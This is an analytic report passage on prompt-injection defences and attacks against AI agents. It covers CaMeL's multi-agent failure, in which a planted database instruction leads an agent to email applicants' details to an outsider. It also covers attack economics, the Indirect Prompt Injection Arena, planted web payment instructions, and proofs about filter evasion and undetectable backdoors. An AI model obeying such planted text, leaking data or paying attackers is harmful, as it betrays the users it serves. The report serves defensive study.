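CaMeL's guarantee for a single agent can fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent coordinated a second that searched a database and a third that sent messages. The user asked the system to send a summary of all job applicants to Julie on Slack. An attacker had planted an instruction in the database to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

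All three agents used CaMeL, and the database agent and the coordinator followed their programs correctly. But the coordinator put the summary into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent's trusted model treated the whole request, including the planted instruction, as its user's words and wrote a program that also sent the email.

The researchers fixed this by giving agents separate channels for instructions and data. The coordinator can tell the messaging agent to send Julie the attached text, but the messaging agent's trusted model never receives that text. The interpreter enforces the separation by rejecting any instruction that contains a tool's output.

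They tested this on a version of AgentDojo that divides each task among several agents, with 949 test cases per model. The attacks succeeded in an average of 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and none with the separate channels. The agents used no data policies, so the results reflect control-flow integrity alone. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, which suggests that these fixed attacks are too weak to show how much protection the newest models need.

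### The cost in completed tasks and computing

Restrictions of this kind make agents less useful. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that such restrictions have reduced task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences with an attacker that rewrote its texts after seeing which ones worked. CaMeL was the most effective overall, but it reduced task completion the most on four of the five models. Ma's team designed one of the competing defences.

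The loss seems smaller with more capable models. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested agents on 112 tasks from industrial maintenance and similar work. Using CaMeL in each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. CaMeL's trusted model has to write code for handling a tool's output before seeing any of it, which is probably easier for models that are better at programming. The researchers still had to add a description of each tool's output format.

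CaMeL also needs more computing. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that it used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent on the median AgentDojo task with GPT-4o. In a test with GPT-4o-mini, *AgentSys* (2026) found that CaMeL used 6.09 million tokens, compared with 2.60 million and 2.37 million for two other defences that restrict an agent's actions. *AttriGuard* (2026) found that CaMeL took ten to a hundred times as long as an undefended agent, or more. All three papers propose rival defences and used older models, so the overhead may be lower in a well-built product.

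Some of the lost tasks are ones that an agent should not do unsupervised. If a user asks an agent to do everything on a to-do list from a web page, CaMeL's trusted model cannot write the program because it has no access to the list's contents. Requests like this are also the most dangerous. When Ma and colleagues used a fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini with no defence, it succeeded in 87.5% of cases where the user let outside text determine the action. For more precise requests, it succeeded in 43.3% or 63.9% of cases, depending on whether the user left details such as the payee to outside text. Refusing the to-do list loses a task on the benchmark, but it prevents whoever wrote the list from controlling the agent.

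### Asking the user

Developers can recover some of these tasks by having a person approve actions that the policy would otherwise block. But people who see too many requests stop reading them, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions. Even experts make such mistakes. Willison gives the example of Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing email in 2025 while jet-lagged.

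Kolluri and colleagues argue that the usual measure of usefulness is unfair to systems such as CaMeL and FIDES. Researchers test these systems without human approvals and compare them with undefended agents that can take any action. Many real agents, however, often ask for approval. GitHub Copilot Chat in Visual Studio Code, for example, reads files on its own but asks the user to approve other actions. An agent that tracks where its data came from can limit its requests to actions that it cannot establish comply with the policy.

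They therefore count how many approvals an agent needs and how many tasks it can complete with at most $k$ approvals each. On AgentDojo, basic information-flow control cut approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without lowering task completion. They then built Prudentia, a version of FIDES whose planning model uses the policies to choose actions less likely to break them. Prudentia cut approvals by a factor of up to 1.9 and, when no approvals were available, completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES.

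Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data, which means declaring it trustworthy. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. This saves time, but if the user overlooks an instruction planted in the email, the agent can act on it without asking again.

These figures measure how often an agent interrupts its user, not how well the user spots attacks. The tests included no attacks and assumed the user would approve every action needed for a task the agent completed. Fewer interruptions may make people more attentive, but the tests did not examine this.

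### Sandboxes and current products

A sandbox limits which files an agent's software can open and which computers it can contact. The operating system or other software enforces these limits, so they hold whatever the model has read. In a sponsored article in SC Media in 2026, the security company Sophos said that most software used to run agents offers a sandbox but often leaves it off by default, and gave Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code and the open-source agent OpenClaw as examples.

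A sandbox does not stop an agent from misusing the access it needs for its work. An agent that must read the budget and send email can still email the budget to the wrong person. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping passwords away from the model and having separate software add them to its requests. A deceived agent might still send such a request, with the password, to an attacker's server. The article therefore recommends tools with a fixed destination, so that the agent can choose which tool to use but not where the request goes.

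According to the same article, no mainstream agent software, including Claude Code, Cursor, GitHub Copilot's agent and Gemini CLI, had adopted CaMeL or the dual-model pattern. This is weak evidence about products in late 2026, because the article is sponsored and Sophos apparently had the same text on its own website by May. Companies may also use parts of these designs without adopting them in full. For example, OpenAI's Safe Url checks whether information from a conversation is about to be sent out, which resembles a confidentiality policy for one kind of action.

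Some products are also moving away from frequent approvals. Willison reported in 2026 that Anthropic had made "auto mode", which lets the agent take more actions without asking the user, the default in Claude Code for its Pro, Max and Team plans. The user's safety then depends more on the model and the automatic checks around it.

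## Repeated attempts, attack costs and attacks seen in practice

An attacker who fails can usually try again, so an agent that resists 99.5% of attacks can still be compromised. The protection a low success rate gives depends on how many attempts the attacker can make, what each attempt costs and what a success is worth.

### From one attempt to a thousand

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, whatever happened in the others. The chance that $k$ attempts all fail is $(1-p)^k$, so the chance of at least one success is

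$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, an attacker has a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. If the developer then makes the agent ten times as resistant, so that only 0.05% of attempts succeed, the attacker needs 1,000 attempts for the same 39% chance. The improvement would discourage an attacker who writes every email by hand, but would hardly matter to one who can generate the extra 900 emails with a program.

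An attacker can also spread the attempts across different victims. At a success rate of 0.5%, a criminal who sends a planted text to 10,000 people's agents can expect 50 successes, and may not care who the victims are. But if the agents all use the same model, the text may work on a large share of them or on almost none, so the actual number could be far from 50.

### Easy cases and hard cases

The formula assumes that every target is equally hard to attack, which is rarely true. When Yin and colleagues tested their trained attacker against GPT-5.6-Terra, 18.3% of its texts worked, so the formula predicts at least one success within ten texts in 87% of cases. The attacker succeeded in only 45.0%. The same gap appears within each kind of task:

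| Test cases | Success per text | Predicted within ten texts | Observed within ten texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 29.2% | 97% | 58.3% |
| Everyday chores | 17.9% | 86% | 45.0% |
| Shopping | 7.9% | 56% | 31.7% |
| All | 18.3% | 87% | 45.0% |

Yin and colleagues do not discuss the gap, but differences in difficulty between cases would produce it. If $s_z$ is the chance that a text works in case $z$, then

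$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[1-(1-s_z)^k\big] \le 1-\big(1-\mathbb{E}_z[s_z]\big)^k.$$

The left side is the average chance of success within $k$ texts, and the right side is what the formula predicts from the average rate. When $k > 1$, the two are equal only if all cases are equally hard. Later texts add little in easy cases, where an earlier one has already worked, or in very hard cases, where nearly all of them fail.

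For example, suppose each text has a 40% chance of working in 45% of cases, and no text works in the rest. The average success rate is then 18%, and the attacker succeeds within ten texts in about 45% of cases, close to the results for Terra. If one text in 1,000 worked in the hard cases, the results after ten texts would be almost the same, but the attacker would break about 80% of all cases within 1,000 texts. A test that stops at ten attempts cannot show whether the remaining cases are safe or would just take more attempts to break.

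The average also doesn't show which companies are most at risk. In this example, a company whose agent does one of the easier tasks faces a 40% chance of harm from a single text, more than twice the published rate, while another company using the same model may face almost no risk.

### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

Human attackers also benefit from repeated attempts. Dziemian and colleagues describe the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a three-week public competition with $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

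The agent called tools through text in 18 scenarios, worked on code in 15, and operated a screen in eight. The participant controlled one fixed piece of what the agent read, such as a product review or a comment on a proposed code change. The harmful action was always related to the agent's task. For instance, the participant might try to get an agent reviewing a code change to approve it without a proper check.

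Participants could try a text, watch the response and ask for a verdict only when the attempt looked promising. They submitted 67,634 attempts for a verdict, and 12.8% of these succeeded, four times the rate for all attempts. Dziemian and colleagues report the rate for all attempts, which is more useful for estimating how much work an attack takes.

The number of successful attacks on each model grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, without levelling off. Levelling off would have been a hopeful sign if it meant that each model had only a few weaknesses and developers could block each one for good. Part of the growth comes from counting variations of the same trick separately, because the organisers removed only exact duplicates. One participant wrote all 63 versions of the simulation trick that worked in 21 scenarios.

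The scenarios varied in difficulty here too. Participants made about 12,000 attempts against Opus 4.5, an average of roughly 320 for each of the 37 scenarios in the final results, which exclude four from a trial round. If 0.5% of attempts had worked in every scenario, participants would have broken about 80% of the scenarios, but they broke 13, or 35%. Some of the difference is probably because participants chose where to focus their effort. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in all 37 scenarios.

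### Attacks that work on other models

The researchers then reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The 44 of these that had broken Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5.

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack able to overcome strong safety training exploits a weakness that most models share. The scenarios may also matter, since Opus 4.5 failed in relatively few of them and those may have been easy to attack whatever the model. Either way, someone with an attack text that works on the most resistant model has less need to find out which model a victim uses.

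A text that has worked once is also far more likely to work than a new one. When the researchers reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. In the competition, one in 200 attempts against Opus 4.5 had succeeded. The attacker's main effort therefore goes into finding the first text that works, at least while the target and the task stay the same.

Newer models can still make old attacks less useful. The collected attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro but 16% on Gemini 3 Pro, which was not in the competition. Nobody had adapted them to the newer model, so the lower figure is weak evidence of how well Gemini 3 Pro would resist a determined attacker.

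### What the competition leaves out

Participants saw the conversation and knew which action to cause, whereas a criminal emailing a stranger would have to guess. The organisers also had companies turn off their filters, and they disabled step-by-step reasoning on most models. A finished product should therefore resist real attackers better than these rates suggest.

Other features of the competition favoured the models. The attacker had one chance to influence the agent and could not build up to the harmful action over several exchanges. Most attacks had to be concealed to count as successes, though a thief who has received the data may not care if the victim notices. The researchers ran each attempt only once, so some that failed might have succeeded on a second run.

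The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on Reflection's open-weight model Beam, lists further rounds of the Arena in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. Gray Swan, which runs the Arena, has since started a three-week contest against agents as companies sell them. The contest should show how much protection the filters and other product safeguards add.

Gray Swan also tested Beam with Shade, an automated attacker that learned partly from techniques used in the Arena and could make up to 200 attempts per scenario. Reflection says that few prompt injection attempts succeeded, but that a persistent search could still succeed in most scenarios. Both can be true because, if all scenarios were equally hard, a success rate of 0.35% per attempt would break half of them within 200 attempts. Shade had trained against Claude models, so an attacker trained against Beam might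 do better.

Reflection's own tests used one fixed attack text, which worked in 3.1% of cases on one benchmark and 3.6% on another. After the company added a short instruction telling the agent to ignore commands in tool outputs, the rates fell to 0.3% and 0%. Reflection acknowledges that these figures do not measure resistance to attackers who adapt.

### When an attack pays

Criminals also need an attack to be worth the effort. Let $P$ be the chance that the whole attack succeeds, however many attempts it involves, $G$ the gain from success and $C$ the total cost, including the attacker's time and the risk of getting caught. The attack pays when

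$$PG > C.$$

Suppose a criminal wants to steal from one company through its AI agent. He can make 100 attempts, each with a 0.5% chance of success, and expects to gain $10,000 if one works. The work costs him $2,000. The table shows how changing each of these numbers affects his decision. All the figures are invented.

| Situation | Chance of success | Gain | Expected gain | Cost | Does it pay? |
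|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 39% | $10,000 | $3,900 | $2,000 | Yes |
| Training makes the model ten times as resistant | 4.9% | $10,000 | $490 | $2,000 | No |
| The provider blocks him after 20 attempts | 9.5% | $10,000 | $950 | $2,000 | No |
| The agent can pay out no more than $1,000 | 39% | $1,000 | $390 | $2,000 | No |
| The model is ten times as resistant, but a program does the work | 4.9% | $10,000 | $490 | $200 | Yes |

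Each of the defences in the table is enough to deter this criminal, though none makes success impossible. Their effects multiply when they are combined. With a more resistant model and a $1,000 limit, the expected gain falls to $49, and even the program in the last row would lose money.

Willison's objection to a filter that catches 99% of attacks holds when the target is valuable and further attempts cost little, as may be the case for a spy. But a fraudster who sends the same text to thousands of strangers for a small gain from each would lose 99% of the income to such a filter, and the fraud may no longer be profitable.

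### The falling cost of attempts

Running a model is now a small part of the cost of an attack. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026) describes research by the security company Bitsight on 16 criminal forums between February and August 2026. One reseller charged $0.053 per million input tokens for GLM, an open-weight model, compared with $1.12 from the official service. If each attempt to write and test a text takes 10,000 input tokens, 1,000 attempts would cost about $11 at the official price and $0.53 from the reseller. Output tokens and use of the target model would add to these costs, but an attacker who expects to gain thousands of dollars would rarely go ahead just because of a $10 saving.

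Stolen access matters more because it hides the attacker. One seller offers a hacking program that runs on stolen keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, so the keys' owners pay for the attacks. The program looks for flaws in computer systems and is not a prompt injection tool, but attackers could use the same keys to practice against an agent at the owners' expense. The seller claims 1,072 findings on 199 machines, which Bitsight could not verify.

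Criminals also trade in customers' accounts. According to ITmedia's *EDR回避も攻撃計画も「月額」で買える？*, the security company Trellix found a bot that buys Claude users' session cookies, the data that keeps a browser logged in. Someone using a stolen session looks much like the real customer. If the provider closes the account, the customer loses access too, and the thief can buy access to another account.

Besides paying for tokens, an attacker still has to find people whose agents can do something valuable, get a text in front of those agents at a suitable moment, and collect the money without being traced. A cheaper model helps with writing the text, but less with these other tasks.

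### What attackers and providers can each do

A company has to release its agent before it knows which attacks people will try, and attackers can then study the released version for as long as they like. They can also practise on an open-weight model, where no provider keeps records, and send the victim only the text that worked best.

If an attacker emails the same text to 10,000 agents, each agent's owner sees one odd email, but the company that runs the model can see 10,000 similar inputs. Reusing an attack saves the attacker work but gives the provider a pattern to search for. The Arena's organisers passed successful attacks to the companies whose models they had broken, so a prize-winning attack may not work for long.

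Blocking accounts is less effective against prompt injection than against jailbreaks. It can still interrupt an attacker who practises on the provider's own service, unless the attacker uses stolen sessions.

A company that hosts its agent can also repair it for everyone at once, as Microsoft did after EchoLeak. With ordinary software, attackers can keep exploiting a known flaw on computers that have not been updated. A change to a filter can take effect in minutes, whereas retraining a model takes longer and may give only partial protection. When Meta moved from Muse-Spark-1.2 to 1.3, the success rate within ten texts of Yin and colleagues' attacker for Terra fell from 35.5% to 22.0%, but the attacker they had trained on version 1.2 still succeeded in most cases.

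Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, says that a company cannot solve prompt injection once and move on. The advantage of fixing a system centrally for all users therefore depends on the provider continuing to find new attacks soon after criminals start using them. People who run an open-weight model themselves lack this advantage because each of them has to install the new version.

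### Planted text on the public web

Google searched Common Crawl, the public web archive, for planted instructions to find out what attackers were doing in practice, and published the results in April 2026. Each monthly snapshot contains 2 to 3 billion pages. Google first used software to find common phrases, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions. It then used its Gemini model to flag text that seemed out of place, and people checked the remaining matches. Most of the early matches were harmless, often research papers and security articles that quoted attacks.

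Much of what remained was mild. Some site owners wanted visiting assistants to change their tone or add context to a summary, and some businesses wanted assistants to recommend them. One page was designed to trap agents by sending them an endless stream of text. Google found only a few attempts to steal data, and the example it describes was a site owner's experiment. Other pages contained commands to delete all the files on a user's computer, though Google thought these commands were unlikely to work.

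The number of malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no absolute numbers, so this could mean a rise from 25 pages to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000. The search left out most social media and could not cover private email. It also started from phrases that pick out crude attacks, while the texts that work best on newer models often read like ordinary business messages, so the finding that attackers were unsophisticated may partly reflect how Google looked for them.

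The security company Forcepoint found some attempts at fraud that were more direct. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes one page with a PayPal link, an amount of $5,000 and full instructions for making the payment. Forcepoint takes this detail as a sign that the author meant the text for immediate use. Other pages had instructions meant to obtain secret keys or to get the agent to credit and recommend a particular consultant.

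Forcepoint also found the same templates on several sites, which it takes as a sign of organised tools. Help Net Security reports that neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. One widely copied text seemed harmless and may have been a test to see which agents would respond.

Later reports suggest that attackers are still interested in payments. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in July that the security company Zscaler had found sites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, 2026) concludes that such interference is already present on the web and is a growing source of tension between websites and the AI systems that read them.

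### Criminal tools

*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, August 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for planting instructions aimed at AI agents. In forum discussions, Bitsight also counted 67% more mentions of a group of topics that included AI agents, indirect prompt injection and the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools. That figure does not show how much interest in prompt injection alone has grown. Jailbreaking was still the most popular subject.

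Instead of planting a web page, some criminals get people to install a malicious tool. Agents can load "skills", which are add-ons that extend what they can do. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tool Repositories* reports that the security company ESET examined 900,000 skills. During the first half of 2026, the number it blocked as malicious rose from about 600 to more than 3,000. The higher figure is about one in 300 of the skills examined. Part of the rise may come from growth in the number of skills available.

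Like planted text, a malicious skill can override the user's instructions, but it can also download and run ordinary malware. In a campaign called FakeGit, about 7,600 fraudulent software projects spread a malicious program, and more than 800 of them posed as skills or connectors for AI agents. The attackers only had to persuade someone to install the software, a method criminals already know well, and did not need to find words that would fool a model.

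### Why damage has lagged behind demonstrations

In these accounts, Google, Forcepoint and ESET describe attempts and malicious tools but do not name anyone who lost money or data because an agent followed planted text. This is weak evidence that nobody has, because a web search finds the planted text but not the agents that followed it. A victim may see only a normal reply, as many people in the Arena's scenarios would have, and a company that discovers a theft may not know how it happened or may not want to disclose it.

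If the damage has been small, the effort an attack takes probably explains much of it. Google says that prompt injection used to seem exotic and difficult to criminals, and that a deceived AI system often could not carry out the harmful action reliably. Phishing and stolen passwords already work, so a criminal has little reason to learn a less dependable method. Researchers, by contrast, can spend weeks on a single success because one demonstration is enough to publish.

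A demonstration also usually starts with an agent that reads the planted text and has the right tools. On the open web, an attacker cannot count on either. Suppose 1,000 agents visit the page with the $5,000 payment instructions. If 1% of them can make payments, 0.5% of those obey, and half of the payments go through, the author can expect

$$1{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.005 \times 0.5 = 0.025$$

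payments, worth $125. These rates are invented, but they show how quickly several small probabilities reduce the reward.

Google expects attacks to grow in number and sophistication, because agents can now do more and criminals are automating their work. The number could grow even if the attacks did not improve. If 20% of visiting agents could make payments instead of 1%, the attacker could expect to make $2,500 from the same page.

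## Can security against determined attackers be perfect?

An attacker who can keep trying will probably get past a defence that fails even occasionally, so researchers have asked whether any defence could work every time. People who say perfect security is impossible may mean that no current model is perfectly robust, that no model ever could be, or that no system containing a model can be secure.

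The claim about present models has strong support, since testers have broken nearly all the models they have attacked. The two broader claims are false without added conditions. A model that gives the same answer to every input is perfectly robust, though useless. An agent whose software cannot send email will not send any, whatever its model writes. Anyone trying to prove that security is impossible must therefore assume that the model or system stays useful in some defined way, and the result depends largely on that definition.

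### A guarantee for image classifiers

Certified robustness is possible for some models. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, studied a method that works with any image classifier. Software makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, runs the classifier on all of them and returns the most common answer. Let $\sigma$ be the strength of the noise, $p_A$ the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common answer, and $p_B$ the probability that it gets the runner-up. No change to the picture smaller than

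$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

can alter the result. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the guarantee covers changes up to

$$R = 0.25 \times (1.28 + 1.28) \approx 0.64.$$

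The proof works because altering the picture shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. If the shift is small compared with the noise, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the classifier's mix of answers cannot change much. Cohen and colleagues showed that, with two categories, a change of size $d$ can lower the leading answer's probability to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - d/\sigma)$ but no further. In the example, a change of 0.3 could lower it from 90% to 75%, and a change of 0.64 could lower it to 50%, where the answer may flip. The proof does not depend on how the classifier works or how the attacker searches, so a cleverer attack cannot overturn it.

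The software has to estimate the probabilities from a sample, so each guarantee has a small chance of being wrong, which more sampling can reduce. The noise also makes the classifier less accurate. The table gives results for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Certified accuracy is the share of photographs that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a guarantee that covers a change of the given size.

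| Size of change | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

A change of size 1.0 could turn one pixel value from black to white, or alter 1,000 values by 8 levels out of 255. A change of 0.64 spread evenly over a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels would move each value by less than half a level. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) extends the same approach to protect against one kind of data poisoning, in which attackers change the labels on training examples.

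Numerical distance is a poor measure of how much two texts differ in meaning. "Do not pay the invoice" adds only two words to "Pay the invoice" but reverses its meaning, while "Please settle the supplier's bill" shares only one word with "Pay the invoice" and means much the same. A guarantee that no two-word change affects the model's response would require the model to treat the two opposite instructions alike, yet would not cover the harmless rewording.

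### Pictures close to a boundary

For some classification problems, no classifier can avoid adversarial examples, as Shafahi, Huang and colleagues proved in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018). Their simplest theorem treats each picture as a point on a sphere in $n$ dimensions. A classifier divides the surface into regions, one for each category. Consider a category whose region covers no more than half the sphere. With probability at least

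$$1 - V\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}}\; e^{-(n-1)\epsilon^2/2},$$

the classifier either gets a random picture from that category wrong or would get it wrong after a change of at most $\epsilon$. The number $V$ is 1 if the category's pictures are spread evenly over the sphere, and larger if they cluster.

In many dimensions, nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to its equator. On an ordinary globe with a radius of 1, the band within 0.1 of the equator covers about 10% of the surface. In 1,000 dimensions, it covers more than 99%. A more complicated boundary does not help, because no other way of halving the sphere leaves more of the surface far from the dividing line.

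With $n = 1{,}000$, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $V = 1$, at least 99.6% of the pictures are misclassified or vulnerable. But if $V$ is 1,000, the formula gives a negative number, so there is no guarantee. Real pictures do cluster, since neighbouring pixels tend to look alike. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) raises a related objection, that such arguments fail if natural pictures lie far from the boundaries of their regions.

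Shafahi and colleagues found that robustness depends less on the number of dimensions than on the variety of the pictures. They enlarged handwritten digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical ones, and proved that this did not change the basic limits on robustness once they scaled the size of the attack to match. Small colour photographs with about as many pixel values as the enlarged digits were much easier to attack. The researchers call the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable "ill-posed", because the answer depends on the data, the attacker and the measure of distance. Their theorems are compatible with the guarantee for smoothing, which covers fewer photographs as the allowed change grows.

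### Behaviour that training leaves behind

Safety training usually makes unwanted behaviour rare without removing it. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that under certain assumptions a long enough prompt can bring such behaviour back. They describe the probabilities that a model gives to different texts as a mixture of a badly behaved component and a well-behaved one:

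$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha)P_+.$$

The attacker writes sentences typical of the bad component. On average, each is more likely under $P_-$ than under $P_+$ by a factor of about $e^\beta$, so the model's predictions shift towards the bad component. After $k$ sentences, the odds in favour of that component are roughly

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\,e^{\beta k}.$$

However small $\alpha$ is, the exponential growth eventually outweighs it. To get the model's average behaviour within $\epsilon$ of the level that defines the bad component, the attacker needs a prompt of about

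$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha}+\log\frac{1}{\epsilon}+\log 4\right)$$

sentences. Suppose $\alpha$ is two in a billion, $\beta$ is 5 and $\epsilon$ is 0.01. The values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ fall within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues estimated for Llama models. The attacker then needs about five sentences. If further training made the bad behaviour a thousand times rarer, the attacker would need only 1.4 more.

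Some common precautions have a similarly small effect. If the developer generates 100 replies and picks the best behaved, the attacker's prompt needs to be about one sentence longer. If the developer puts safety instructions at the start of the input, the attacker needs a longer prompt, with the increase roughly proportional to the length of the instructions. In a test on Llama 2 13B Chat, about three sentences generated by a copy trained to behave badly changed the original model's behaviour, which was close to the predicted number.

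The theorem assumes that the bad component stays bad whatever text comes before it, and that each new sentence keeps distinguishing it from the good one. Wolf and colleagues could not extract real components from a model, so they used separately trained models as stand-ins. A developer could avoid the theorem's result by removing the behaviour completely, or perhaps by limiting the length of prompts. The theorem does not cover filters outside the model. It also concerns a model's behaviour rather than its competence, so a prompt that makes a model sound malicious may still not get expert help with a crime.

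### Judging what a text means

A provider could leave the model as it is and block harmful output. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) argues that no filter can do this perfectly by judging what a text means. When the output is a computer program, the argument uses Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it will behave in a forbidden way. For example, a program might run a second program to the end and then delete the user's files. To determine whether it will ever delete them, a filter would have to determine whether the second program ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do this for all programs.

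*Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) applies similar reasoning to a sandbox. Passing tests cannot prove that nothing ever escapes from the sandbox, because that claim covers every input and every step of every run.

These results rule out a method that works for every program, but a developer may still be able to prove that a particular program is safe. For example, a program that only prints a greeting will not delete any files. A filter could reject every program that it cannot prove safe, though it would also reject some harmless ones. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, because their memory is limited, though checking what programs do remains hard in practice. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026), another study of whether algorithms can enforce rules on a model's output, qualifies its results for limited outputs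 and restricted kinds of program.

Glukhov and colleagues have a second argument, which applies to texts of limited length. Suppose a user and a model share a code that the provider does not know, and the provider regards a harmful text as equally harmful in code. Any text that looks harmless could then encode a harmful one. The provider cannot tell from the output alone, so a filter that never misses a harmful text must block everything.

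This proof assumes that a provider sees only the output and must judge it with certainty. A real provider can also read the request, where the user may have had to explain the code. It can refuse to output unreadable text, which stops simple ciphers but not codes that look like ordinary prose. It could also restrict the model to approved answers, which would be safe but much less useful. Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating misuse as a security problem, controlling who can use a model, and monitoring what they do.

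### Filters weaker than the model

Companies want filters that cost much less to run than the model they protect. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that for some models, no such filter can recognise every harmful prompt. Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but slow to solve. The solver has to compute

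$$r^{2^t} \bmod n,$$

which means squaring a number $r$ over and over, $t$ times, and keeping only the remainder after division by $n$. As far as anyone knows, the solver cannot skip steps or share the work among many computers. But the person who created the puzzle chose $n$ as the product of two secret prime numbers, and knowing them provides a shortcut.

In the proof, the attacker encrypts a harmful request so that the puzzle's answer unlocks it. The puzzle and the encrypted request look like random digits. A program that writes innocent prompts normally uses random digits to choose its words, but the attacker gives it these digits instead. The resulting prompt looks innocent to any filter that doesn't have time to solve the puzzle. The model works backwards from the words to the digits, solves the puzzle and carries out the request.

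Ball and colleagues built this model for the proof, and they admit that its behaviour is contrived. Ordinary models do not search their prompts for hidden puzzles. But they argue that weaknesses in cryptography have often seemed artificial until someone exploited them, and cite a flaw that cost users of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network over $60 million in 2016. They conclude that no filter outside a model can make it safe, but the proof shows only that such filters cannot protect every possible model. The theorem also does not cover filters that read the model's internal numbers, like the probe in Anthropic's newer classifiers.

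They prove a similar result for output filters, even ones with more computing power than the model. But this result applies only when the harm is hard to recognise because it depends on the solution to a puzzle hidden in the output. If an expert can easily see that a reply describes how to make a weapon, the theorem does not rule out a filter that learns to do the same.

A filter could also rewrite dangerous prompts instead of rejecting them. *The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) proves that such a filter cannot make every prompt safe if it leaves safe prompts unchanged and turns similar prompts into similar ones. For example, if prompts with a danger score below 1 are safe, the filter must leave prompts that score 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 unchanged. Because it treats similar prompts similarly, it must also leave unchanged the prompt that this sequence approaches, which scores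 exactly 1 and is therefore not safe.

A prompt exactly on the threshold may do little harm. Bhatt and colleagues must also assume that danger rises steeply in some direction to prove that clearly unsafe prompts get through too. Real text consists of separate tokens and does not vary smoothly like the score in this example. For a finite set of prompts, they show that a filter that makes every prompt safe must turn at least two different prompts into the same one. A filter that answers many harmful requests with one standard refusal already does this, and they say that their main theorems do not cover filters that reject prompts.

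### Backdoors that no test can find

A company that buys a model may want proof that it contains no backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires a dishonest firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm can plant a backdoor that makes the classifier approve any application after a tiny change, such as a different last digit in the amount. It could then sell approvals to applicants.

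One version of the backdoor uses a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. In outline, the altered digits carry the signature, and the classifier changes its decision when the signature is valid. Finding an input that triggers the backdoor would require forging a signature, so the bank will not find one by testing the classifier. A second version stays hidden even if the bank can inspect the whole model and its training data. The firm runs the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers that training starts from. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that this second version stays hidden for particular simple classifiers, assuming certain mathematical problems are hard.

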